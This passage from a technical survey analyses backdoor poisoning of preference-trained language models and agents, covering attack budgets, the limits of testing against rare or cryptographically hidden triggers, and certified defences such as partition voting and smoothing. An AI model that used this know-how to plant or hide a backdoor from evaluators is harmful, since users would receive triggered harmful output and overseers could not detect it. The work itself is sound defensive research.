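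| Comparisons $N$ | $\varepsilon$ | $B$, if proportional to $\varepsilon$ | $B$, if proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Most the backdoor adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.000001 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.000005 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

A developer who increases the preference data from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million can advertise an average-case guarantee up to a hundred times stronger, but models trained on either dataset give the same harmful answer when someone types the trigger.

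The number of poisoned comparisons an attacker needs can't stay constant forever as the dataset grows. With a billion comparisons and $p = 10^{-6}$, honest annotators would supply about 1,000 triggered comparisons, as many as the attacker. At that point $\varepsilon$ equals $p$, and clean data start to provide useful information about the trigger. For a rare trigger, reaching that point would take far more comparisons than any realistic preference dataset contains.

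In the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data had little effect because it didn't show the model how to treat harmful requests, with or without the trigger. The researchers always included as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned items, so the data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. The result agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory, in which the number of poisoned items an attacker needs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Clean data can still help if it comes last. When the researchers planted a different backdoor in a partly trained model and then continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened.

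For preference data the evidence is thinner, and some of it points the other way. Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Fu and colleagues held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes at 3% gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, and took this as a sign that the share matters more than how many poisoned prompts the policy sees. Fu and colleagues fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the attacker's success rises in proportion to the poisoned share. For Llama-3-8b, each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency of Tesla mentions by about four. On this curve a share of 0.1% raises the frequency by only about 15%, from a very low starting point, although they conclude that even a tiny amount of poison can matter a great deal. The curve comes from the weak trigger "What do you think?", so a more unusual phrase may have a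 larger effect. Whether 2,100 comparisons would still produce Rando and Tramèr's backdoor in a dataset ten times as large is still unknown.

### Do robust methods resist triggers?

Almost all of these attacks succeeded against standard training, not against the algorithms with proven guarantees. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues included triggers in their experiments, so the best available evidence comes from related methods.

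One such method is rDPO, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that corrects for random label flips. Fu and colleagues used it to train Llama-2-7b on poisoned comparisons. The trigger lowered the model's helpfulness score by 38 points and its harmlessness score by 19, compared with 37 and 23 under ordinary DPO. This is unsurprising, because random flips are spread evenly over the data, whereas a backdoor attack's false labels are concentrated on the triggered prompts and all point the same way, so in training they resemble a consistent preference. IPO, a variant designed to overfit less, had the smallest drops, at 30 and 16 points. However, without the trigger, its helpfulness score differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for ordinary DPO.

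The closest thing to a test of Mandal and colleagues' trimming step is a much older experiment on images. Shen and Sanghavi (2018) used the same cycle of trimming and refitting in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. They had noticed that a network learns clean images sooner than poisoned ones, so a high loss early in training helps identify the poisoned images. Their method removed an image backdoor when they stopped each round of training early, but performed poorly when they didn't. A network that trains for long enough also fits the poisoned images, and their loss then no longer distinguishes them from clean ones.

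Trimming is likely to work less well on preference data. Image labels are mostly correct, so a poisoned image stands out early in training because its loss is high. Honest preference labels are so noisy that, even then, most high-loss comparisons would be honest.

Yang and colleagues tested their trimmed version of direct preference optimization on three public preference datasets, against random label flips and flips meant to steer the model towards a chosen policy. Trimming helped most when the flips fell on the most influential comparisons. However, their attacker can't add text to prompts, so these results don't show how well the method would work against a planted trigger word.

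No published experiment appears to have tested a trigger attack on a language model trained with a provably robust algorithm. The successful attacks therefore don't prove that a robust algorithm would fail. They do show that backdoors can be planted in real models, so we can no longer hope that doing so is too hard in practice.

### How many test prompts it takes to meet a trigger

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor by proof might try to find it by testing. Suppose a tester draws $m$ prompts independently from the ordinary distribution $\rho$. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability $1-p$, so the probability that all of them lack it is

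$$(1-p)^m \leq e^{-pm}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\eta$ once

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{p}.$$

To meet the trigger with 95% probability, the tester sets $\eta = 0.05$, which makes the numerator about 3.

| Trigger frequency $p$ | Prompts for a 95% chance of meeting it | Prompts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| one in a million (running example) | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
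| one in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including the running example's trigger even once. If the trigger does appear, the tester finds the backdoor only if it works on that prompt and somebody recognises the response as bad. If the backdoor works on one triggered prompt in ten, the tester needs 30 million prompts instead of 3 million.

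Random testing has the same blind spot as the theorem because a clean test result is itself an average-case guarantee. Suppose 10,000 random prompts all receive a best response. If the average loss were above 0.0003, a run of successes that long would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the tester can be 95% confident that the average loss is lower. (The general figure is about $3/m$, with rewards between 0 and 1.)

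The test's bound is more than 150 times tighter than the theorem's 0.05, and 59 flawless responses would be enough to match the theorem. Unlike a test, the theorem applies before anyone trains the model and covers every attack within the budget. But if the developer already has the trained policy and can judge its responses reliably, a modest test gives a better bound on the policy's average loss. Both bounds are still far above 0.000001, the level at which the backdoor would start to show.

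### Can a cleverer tester do better?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves lower bounds for testers who see only the model's outputs, whether they apply better statistics to the same prompts or search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear.

The bound for a passive tester, who draws prompts at random, compares two models. They behave identically on ordinary inputs, but on triggered inputs one of them has a loss that is higher by $L$. In actual use, where the trigger has frequency $q$, their average losses differ by $qL$. If none of the $m$ test prompts contains the trigger, the tester sees the same thing from both models and has to give both the same estimate. Srivastava shows that for at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

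$$\frac{qL}{4}\,(1-p)^m.$$

(A direct calculation gives twice as much. If the tester must use one number for two values that lie $qL$ apart, the two errors add up to at least $qL$, so the larger one is at least half of that.)

Suppose the attacker gets the trigger into a document that many people's agents read, so that 10% of inputs contain it, and $L$ is 1. After 100,000 random tests with $p = 10^{-6}$, the published bound is about 0.023. No statistical method can reliably tell a harmless model from one that fails on a tenth of its inputs, because the trigger doesn't appear in the test data about 90% of the time.

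An adaptive tester chooses each prompt in the light of earlier responses. To show that this may not help, Srivastava lets a random function decide which inputs count as triggered, so that they make up a share $p$ of all inputs and follow no pattern. Each new prompt then has a probability $p$ of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chose it, and $m$ prompts find one with probability at most $mp$. The resulting lower bound on the error is

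$$\frac{pL}{4}\,(1-mp).$$

This bound contains $p$ where the passive bound has $q$, because a random set of inputs is, on average, as rare in actual use as in testing. With $p = 10^{-6}$ the bound is below 0.0000003, which is too small to matter in practice. The limit on finding the trigger is more informative, since 100,000 well-chosen prompts have at most a 10% chance of finding it. Srivastava relies on cryptography for triggers that are common in use and still hidden from an adaptive tester. If the trigger depends on a function that only someone with a secret key can invert, every input in actual use can carry the trigger, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing an input that does.

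These are worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they don't describe typical trained models. Real triggers often have a pattern, and real backdoors often respond to inputs other than the exact trigger. Paraphrases partly activated some of the backdoors in *PoisonBench*. In the study by Bowers and colleagues, the poisoned classifiers were easier to fool with requests that resembled the trigger, which might alert a tester. This side effect often disappeared when the training data already included correctly labelled prompt injections, which are requests containing text written to manipulate the model.

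A tester who guesses the right kind of trigger can make it common in the test. If one test prompt in a hundred contained a file path with the relevant company's name, 300 prompts would probably include the trigger that Hu and colleagues planted. Other triggers are much harder to guess. Bowers and colleagues used one containing a random password of 20 letters and digits, which has about $7 \times 10^{35}$ possibilities. Unless something similar to the password also sets off the backdoor, no practical amount of testing will find it.

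## Certificates that hold at each input

Testing fails against a rare trigger because the tester has to produce the trigger before the attacker uses it. A certificate avoids this problem because the developer can compute one for each prompt as it arrives, including a prompt that an attacker has just typed. The certificate consists of a number $k$ and a proof that changing $k$ or fewer training items could not have altered the response to that prompt.

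### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard method for image classifiers. It has four steps.

1. Divide the training data into $S$ shards that have no item in common. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each item to a shard on the basis of that item alone.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give the input $x$ to all $S$ models and return the answer with the most votes.
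4. Let $n_a(x)$ be the number of votes for the winner and $n_b(x)$ the number for the runner-up. Certify the answer against $k$ changes if

$$n_a(x) - n_b(x) \;\geq\; 2k + 1.$$

If each change affects only one shard, it affects only one model. At worst that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by 2. The winner therefore stays ahead after $k$ changes if its original lead was more than $2k$. For example, if 500 models split 400 to 100, the lead is 300 and the winner stays ahead after up to 149 changes. The proof holds even if a single bad item gives the attacker full control of its model, and it needs no assumption about linear rewards or coverage.

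The assignment rule matters because, if the developer assigned items to shards in rotation, an attacker could insert one item at the start and move every later item to a different shard. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise two models trained on the same shard could vote differently. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the items within each shard and fix the random seeds.

The developer has only the received data, which may already be poisoned. The certificate still holds because the theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by at most $k$ changes. If the winning answer leads by $2k+1$ votes on the received data, the clean data would have produced the same answer.

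Suppose an attacker has planted 100 poisoned comparisons, each in a different one of 500 shards. On an ordinary harmful request, all 500 models refuse. When the request contains the trigger, the 100 poisoned models comply, but the other 400 were trained without the trigger and still refuse. The ensemble therefore refuses by 400 votes to 100, and this lead certifies the refusal against up to 149 changes to the training data, more than the 100 the attacker made.

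The certificate guarantees only the answer that clean data would have produced. That answer is good only if models trained without the trigger generalize well from ordinary prompts to triggered ones. The certificate therefore does not contradict the earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee good behaviour on triggered prompts when the trigger is much rarer than the corruption.

### Can partitioning handle a backdoor?

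Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, write that their own method can deal with backdoor attacks "where these partitioning approaches cannot". Their definition of a backdoor attack explains the disagreement with the example above. The developer starts from a clean input $x$, and the attacker may replace it with any $x'$ in a set $V(x)$, such as all images that differ slightly from $x$. The certificate has to show that

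$$f_{D'}(x') \text{ is safe for every } x' \in V(x) \text{ and every dataset } D' \text{ within the budget,}$$

where $f_{D'}$ is the model trained on $D'$. A vote at $x$ gives no information about the vote at $x'$, so under this definition the statement is correct. A developer who has certified a set of clean test prompts has not certified the same prompts with a trigger added.

The statement no longer holds if the developer waits for $x'$ to arrive and counts the votes for that input. The developer then doesn't need to know which part of the prompt is the trigger, or even whether there is one.

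The two approaches also count different things as failures. Sosnin and colleagues include errors caused by small changes to an input, which can fool even an unpoisoned model. In their medical-imaging experiment, changes of at most 0.009 per pixel reduced certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoned training data. A partition certificate covers only output changes caused by changes in the training data.

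Sosnin and colleagues' method needs just one model. During training, it tracks an interval for each weight, wide enough to contain every value that an attack could have produced. It then checks whether any weights within those intervals would give an unsafe answer. Its simplest form takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. The intervals widen as training proceeds, so useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data. In a comparison on handwritten digits, they found no setting in which their bounds beat partitioning, although partitioning needed 3,000 models. For a chatbot, $V(x)$ would have to include every string that someone might add to a prompt, which would probably make the bounds much looser.

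### Certifying total reward or a single action

An agent makes a sequence of decisions, so a developer can certify either the whole sequence or each decision. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does both for agents that learn from recorded games. It splits the recordings among up to 50 policies, which vote on every move. The winning action in a given state is safe from $k$ changes to the recordings if it leads by more than $2k$ votes.

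To bound the total reward, Wu and colleagues work out which actions could win the vote in each state if an attacker changed $k$ recordings. They follow every resulting branch of the game and take the lowest total they find. This search assumes a deterministic game with a fixed start and covers only states the agent can reach in it. If the trigger never appears in those states, the bound doesn't account for it. Even without a trigger, the total can depend on very few decisions. In Wu and colleagues' Pong example, one bad move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the point.

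Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend both certificates to games with chance events. They train 50 policies with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to training so that no single item has much influence on the result. Let $\kappa$ measure how much influence $k$ changed items can have, and let $J$ be the expected total reward, which can't be negative. If we leave out a small additive term, the bound on the reward after an attack is

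$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\geq\; e^{-\kappa} J(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on clean data and $\tilde\pi$ the one trained on poisoned data. For a single state, let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the shares of policies that choose the most popular action and the runner-up. The most popular action stays the same if

$$e^{-\kappa} s_a \;>\; e^{\kappa} s_b.$$

Suppose 95% of the policies would brake in a given state and 5% would accelerate. The second condition holds for any $\kappa$ below 1.47. Just below that value, the decision to brake is certain not to change, but the reward bound guarantees only 23% of the original reward. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the reward bound guarantees 90%, but an action that wins by 52% to 48% isn't certified.

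The difference between the two certificates matters for reading the headline result. On Freeway, an Atari game, Liu and colleagues guarantee at least half of the reward with 7.17% of the recordings poisoned, whereas they put the figure for COPA at 0.008%. That is an improvement of nearly 900 times, but a rare trigger fits easily inside a loss of one half. (The comparison is also indirect, because COPA certifies one particular run and Liu and colleagues certify an expectation.)

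The gain for individual actions, the one that matters for a trigger, is smaller. Among policies that play about equally well, the average number of poisoned recordings that an action can tolerate rises from 10.1 to 58.7 on Freeway, but only from 6.6 to 7.6 on Breakout. Adding more noise strengthens the certificates but makes the policy play worse. With one learning algorithm on Breakout, the highest noise level raised the tolerated number to 21.7 but cut the average score from 389 to 103.

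### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Changing an early token affects all later ones, and many differently worded responses may be equally good. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. A response is stable if no attack within the budget can change any token in it. It is valid if no such attack can make the model produce a specified harmful token or phrase.

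Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a harmful request. Eleven choose "I", nine choose "Sorry" and none choose "Sure". Changing one vote can produce a tie between "I" and "Sorry", so the token isn't stable against even one change, although both words probably begin a refusal. To make "Sure" win, an attacker has to give it more votes than either of the other words. Six changed votes aren't enough, because "I" or "Sorry" will still have at least seven of the remaining 14. The token is therefore valid against six changes.

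Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this number in the general case. It moves votes from the leading token to the harmful one until the leader is level with the second, then takes votes from both until they are level with the third, and so on. But the developer has to specify the harmful text in advance, so a certificate against "Sure" doesn't cover "Certainly".

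To certify a longer response, the models vote on one token at a time, each continuing from the tokens that have already won. If all the tokens so far are stable against $k$ changes, the attacker can't have altered the text that the models are continuing, so the certificate for the next token is sound. The certificate for the whole response is the weakest of those for its tokens. Voting on each token is slow because every model has to finish one token before any can start the next. Alternatively, the models can each write several tokens and vote on whole phrases, but small differences in wording then split the vote.

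For preference training, Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into 20 shards. They used DPO to train three language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on each shard. The table gives the share of test prompts for which they could certify the first token of the response. The run-off method adds a second round of voting between the two leading tokens.

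| Model | Stable, $k=1$ | Stable, $k=9$ | Stable with run-off, $k=9$ | Valid, $k=1$ | Valid, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 62.0% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.4% | 100% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 100% | 38.6% |

Without the run-off, the stable part of a response averaged about six tokens at $k=1$ and half a token or less at $k=9$. A simple vote among 20 models can tolerate at most nine changes, because ten changed votes are enough for a tie. Rando and Tramèr's attack used at least 212 false comparisons, far more than these certificates cover.

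Ghitu and Wicker also report collective certificates, which limit how many prompts in a batch of 100 an attacker can alter with the same set of changes. These figures are much better than those for prompts certified one at a time, and the two are hard to reconcile. With OLMo-1B and seven changes, the collective figure for first-token validity is 100%, while the individual figure is 82.6%. If no attack could alter any prompt in the batch, every prompt would also be safe individually, so the individual figure should also be 100% if that bound is tight, as Ghitu and Wicker say it is. In addition, the printed formula assumes the attacker can use only models that already vote for the harmful token, while the proof excludes exactly those models. The individual figures are safer to use, and they are also the relevant ones if a backdoor needs to work on only one prompt.

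The results for tool calls, in which an agent selects an external program to run, are much stronger. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median test case was certified against 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, which is about the maximum possible with 500 models. Most of the models must therefore have given the same answer in at least half of the cases. That seems plausible, since they were choosing from a short list and had already learned a good deal before fine-tuning.

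The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare it with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much the splitting reduced accuracy. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per call instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

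They also tested 20-shard ensembles against the brand- and politics-related backdoors from *PoisonBench*. In the most vulnerable case, the trigger made a single model mention Tesla 48.9 percentage points more often than a clean model, but the ensemble only 5.7 points more often. The backdoor affected the ensemble less for every model and target. The certificates can't explain this, because 10% of the comparisons were poisoned and every shard would have contained many poisoned examples. Each shard's model also trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned less about everything, including the trigger. The trigger was "What do you think?", which had been weak in earlier experiments, so a rare word might affect the ensemble's vote more.

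### Covering the training data and the input together

Some developers need a guarantee before the triggered input arrives, as in Sosnin and colleagues' definition. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a general way to construct one. It uses randomized smoothing, which adds so much random noise that an attacker's small changes make little difference. The method trains multiple models, each on a random sample of the data with noise added. Each model then classifies a noisy copy of the test input, and the models vote. The proof bounds how far the attack can shift the probability distribution of the noisy training data and test input. If the shift is small, the vote shares can't change much.

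Suppose an attacker can move each poisoned training image, and also the test image, by a distance of at most $c$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. For a bag with $s$ poisoned images, the size of the attack relative to the noise is

$$r = \frac{c}{\sigma}\sqrt{s+1},$$

where the 1 stands for the trigger in the test image. If 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, a model trained on all of them has $s = 100$ and $r \approx 10c/\sigma$. A bag of 100 images contains one poisoned image on average, which gives $r \approx 1.4c/\sigma$. Sampling thus achieves the same protection with about a seventh of the noise.

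This explains Rose and Oprea's advantage over RAB, an earlier method that adds noise without sampling. They compared the two on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, using a backdoor attack that altered images but not their labels. With 2% of the training images poisoned, they certified the correct answer for over 45% of test images, while RAB certified none. But 45% is low for a task with two possible answers, because a classifier that always answers "1" is immune to every attack and is right about half the time.

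The trigger in this experiment also had to be tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the permitted distance is equivalent to turning one black pixel white. The attacker can alter training items but not add or remove any. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for colour photographs. Their framework also allows noise that randomly replaces discrete features, which would be the natural choice for text. But to hide a secret word, the noise would have to replace words so often that it might also destroy the request.

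### What it would cost to tolerate 1,000 changes

In the running example, the attacker may rewrite 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons. A lead of $2k+1$ requires at least 2,001 shards, which leaves about 50 comparisons in each, and all 2,001 models have to agree. Because the labels are noisy, more than 13 of those 50 would on average be wrong even without an attack. If 1% of the models vote for the same alternative, the certificate covers only 980 changes.

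The figure of 2,001 also relies on two favourable assumptions. Levine and Feizi count a rewritten item as one removal and one insertion because the new version may hash to a different shard, so each rewrite can affect two models. A developer can prevent this by assigning comparisons to shards by serial numbers that the attacker can't alter. If the attacker can change only labels, a hash that ignores labels has the same effect.

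The other assumption is that the developer sees the votes from clean data. If the attacker has already corrupted 1,000 of 2,001 models, the 1,001 clean models still produce the right answer, but the developer sees a lead of one vote and can't certify anything. The developer needs 4,001 models to have a lead of 2,001 after an attack has reduced it by 2,000. The table gives the minimum for each case, assuming all the clean models agree.

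| What the developer wants | Rewritten comparisons stay in their shard | Rewritten comparisons can change shard |
|---|---|---|
| The clean answer still wins | 2,001 shards of about 50 | 4,001 shards of about 25 |
| The developer can also certify it after the attack | 4,001 shards of about 25 | 8,001 shards of about 12 |

Training so many models need not take much more computation than training one, because each is trained on only a small part of the data. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 models in under two hours on one graphics processor. Running them all takes much more computation than running one. At 0.3 seconds per model, 2,001 models would need ten minutes for one tool call, unless the developer ran them in parallel. In RLHF, the developer must also split the prompts used to train the policy. If all the policies train on the same prompts, as they might if the developer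 reuses the annotators' prompts, one triggered prompt could affect every vote.

The minimum shard size depends on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of photographs.

A better voting scheme may not help much. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best possible learner needs $n$ clean items to answer a given input correctly, then no defence trained on $N$ items can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones at that input. They reason that with $N/n$ poisoned items, a random sample of $n$ items would contain one on average. They prove the conjecture for several simple tasks, including one in which every input has its own unrelated label and the learner can only memorize.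 If the conjecture holds, a defence can tolerate 1,000 changes among 100,000 comparisons only if a model can learn the right response from roughly 100 clean comparisons, up to a constant factor.

If the conjecture is true, simple voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, improve the certificates by letting the models' training sets overlap, but larger gains would have to come from models that need less data. Using different data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, alone doubled the number of changes tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

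The developer needs far fewer shards if they know who wrote each comparison. Suppose the attacker controls ten annotators who have written 100 comparisons each. If the developer keeps each annotator's work in one shard, those 1,000 comparisons affect at most ten models, and 21 shards of about 4,800 comparisons could be enough. Wu and colleagues apply the same principle when they count a whole recorded game as one item. Grouping by annotator fails if the attacker can open as many annotator accounts as they like.

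### Certified rates and safe responses

Papers on certificates usually report a rate. Ghitu and Wicker, for example, certified OLMo-1B's first token against one change for 94.6% of test prompts. This rate is again an average over ordinary inputs, which are unlikely to include a rare trigger, and adding the trigger to a prompt can make its certificate much weaker. In the example with 500 models, the trigger cut the lead from 500 votes to 300. COPA's stability ratio has a similar limitation. It is the share of time steps in a game at which the action is certified, and the step with the trigger may not be among them.

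To protect triggered prompts, the developer has to compute the certificate for every prompt in use and withhold the response when the certificate is below $k$. The published rate still indicates how often responses to ordinary prompts would be withheld. For Gemma2-2B at $k = 9$, a simple vote would fail to certify even the first token in nine out of ten responses.

A certified response may also be wrong or harmful, because the certificate shows only that the attacker didn't cause it. The tool-calling ensemble chose the wrong tool in a third of cases, and a strong certificate for one of those choices would only confirm that clean data leads to the same mistake. Models can also agree because they have learned very little. When Ghitu and Wicker certified phrases, later phrases in a response were often more robust than the first ones, because the models tended to give the same stock refusal.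 They report that small shards made this more common.

The most serious case is a fault that all the models share. Ghitu and Wicker's models start from the same pretrained network, and their certificates cover only changes to the data used after that. If an attacker has poisoned the pretraining text, as Hu and colleagues did, every model may have the same backdoor. All of them could then vote for the attacker's command on a triggered prompt, and the harmful response would receive the strongest certificate.

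## Guarantees for targeted inputs and for subgroups

Certifying every response against 1,000 changes requires thousands of models, and many responses may still go uncertified. Some theorems give weaker guarantees than this, but stronger ones than an ordinary average-case bound. They cover attacks on one particular input, bound the loss within small groups of inputs, or apply to the loss measured as if every prompt contained an added trigger.

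### An attacker who sees the test input first

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows which input the model will face and chooses the poison to make the model fail there. Theorists study this mainly for classifiers with two labels. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of training items the attacker may replace. (This is the same quantity as $\varepsilon$, but the results below are usually written with $\eta$.) Let $S'$ range over all datasets the attacker can produce from the clean one, and let $h_{S'}$ be the classifier trained on $S'$. The untargeted and targeted errors are

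$$\max_{S'}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h_{S'}(x) \neq y\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\exists\, S':\; h_{S'}(x) \neq y\big].$$

An untargeted attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all inputs, while a targeted attacker can prepare a different one for each input. Suppose an attacker can make the model fail on any one of 100 equally common inputs, but never on two at once. The untargeted error is then 1%, and the targeted error is 100%.

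Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, give an almost equally extreme example. Half of the inputs lie on a circle and are labelled +1, and the other half lie on a parallel circle below it and are labelled −1. To make the learner fail at a chosen point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the poisoned data perfectly. Flipping 0.1% of the labels this way causes errors on less than 0.07% of inputs, but the attacker can put the arc anywhere and so can target nearly any input. Gao and colleagues prove that any learner that would approach perfect accuracy on clean data has this weakness, however small the fixed share of the data the attacker can corrupt.

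If the poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows, the targeted error can still go to zero. Their method splits $N$ items into about $\sqrt{kN}$ parts, where $k$ is the number of poisoned items, then trains one classifier on each part and takes a vote, as in the vote-based certificates. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $N = 100{,}000$, there are 10,000 parts of 10 items, and the attacker can reach at most a tenth of them. With the same $k$ and 10 million items, there are 100,000 parts of 100, and the attacker can reach at most 1%. Ordinary training did not show this resilience in their experiments, and more accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be easier to attack.

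### How large the targeted error has to be

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) works out the best possible error when $\eta$ stays fixed. Let $d$ now be the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. In the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on clean data, the optimal targeted error is of order $\eta d$. The proofs give a learner whose error is never above $42\eta d$, and a distribution on which every learner's error is at least $\eta d/32$ or 1%, whichever is smaller.

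The learner splits the data into about $7\eta N$ parts and trains a classifier on each, so the attacker can affect at most a sixth of the classifiers. Each part contains about $1/(7\eta)$ items, and a classifier trained on that many errs on at most a $7\eta d$ fraction of inputs on average. So on all but a $6 \times 7\eta d$ fraction of inputs, fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would be wrong without an attack. Even if the attacker makes another sixth wrong, the majority is still right.

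For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues put nearly all the probability on one common input and give each of $d-1$ rare inputs probability $\eta/2$. An attacker who targets a rare input can usually relabel every copy of it, so the learner has to guess its correct label.

Suppose the attacker replaces 10 of 100,000 items, so that $\eta = 0.0001$, and $d = 10$. The learner trains 70 classifiers on about 1,430 items each, and its targeted error is at most 4.2%. At least 95.8% of ordinary inputs are therefore safe on average, even from an attacker who aims all ten items at them. The lower bound is 0.003%, so the constants leave a wide gap between the two bounds. At the running example's $\eta = 1\%$, the upper bound exceeds 100% once $d$ reaches 3.

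This learner withstands Gao and colleagues' attack because each of its classifiers trains on so little data. At $\eta = 0.1\%$, a classifier trains on about 143 items, and roughly nine in ten classifiers get no flipped labels from the two arcs. They would miss a genuine exception of that size just as easily, so more clean data doesn't bring the learner to perfect accuracy.

### When honest labels are noisy

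Honest preference labels are too noisy for the realizable setting, which assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and measures how much worse the learner does than the best classifier in the class.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses a coin to explain the difficulty. A learner sees a series of tosses and must predict the next one. The attacker knows how that toss will land and can change a share $\eta$ of the tosses the learner sees. Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and $\eta = 2\%$, so the attacker can change 200 of them. The number of heads is rarely more than 200 away from 5,000, so the attacker can almost always make the wrong side the majority. A learner that predicts the majority will then be wrong almost every time, while a random guess would be right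 half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every deterministic learner there is a distribution on which an attacker can raise the learner's error to roughly twice that of the best classifier.

A learner can do better by picking about $1/\eta$ tosses at random, here 50, and predicting the majority outcome. On average, one of the 50 has been changed, and this changes the prediction only if the others are almost evenly split, which happens roughly one time in ten. The excess error is then of order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

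For a general class, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a classifier at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{training error}}$. An attack can shift any training error by at most $\eta$, so it changes each probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\lambda\eta}$. Raising $\lambda$ makes the choice more accurate but less stable. The best compromise gives an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithms, and no learner can improve on that rate. More data doesn't help, because for any learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attack keeps working at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

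At $\eta = 0.0001$ and $d = 10$, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 3.2%, compared with 0.1% for $\eta d$. These figures show only how the error scales. With its published constants, the agnostic upper bound is about 9 in this example, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. With 100,000 items, the bound stays above 1 even if the attacker changes only one item.

The learner's random choices don't need to be secret. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomized learner into one that does equally well against an attacker who knows its random bits. The new learner draws one random number $r$ between 0 and 1, and answers "1" wherever the original learner would answer "1" with probability at least $r$. If an attack lowers that probability from 60% to 50%, it changes the answer only when $r$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, whether or not the attacker knows $r$. The argument requires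 that inputs don't depend on $r$, so it doesn't cover someone who chooses an input after learning $r$.

### Inputs that ordinary use never produces

All these theorems draw the test input from the same distribution as the clean data. The attacker learns what the input is but doesn't choose it. For a policy, the corresponding guarantee would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\max_A \Delta_A(x)\Big] \leq B.$$

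The targeted guarantee considers the worst corruption for each input, but it still averages the resulting losses over all inputs. The mean loss on triggered prompts can therefore be as high as $B/p$, as before. In the example with a targeted error of 4.2%, the learner may fail on every triggered input if the trigger appears in 4.2% of inputs or fewer. Errors on a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use add nothing to the average that the guarantee bounds. Gao and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues both describe backdoors as combining poisoning with a change to the test input, which their theorems don't cover.

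Balcan and colleagues' guarantee covers inputs from outside the ordinary distribution, but their learner may abstain. It answers at $x$ only if all classifiers with a training error of at most $\eta$ agree on the label of $x$. To check this, it retrains once for each possible label, forcing the classifier to give $x$ that label, and compares the training errors. For linear classifiers in nine dimensions, with evenly spread data and 1% of it poisoned, the learner can answer on more than 80% of inputs.

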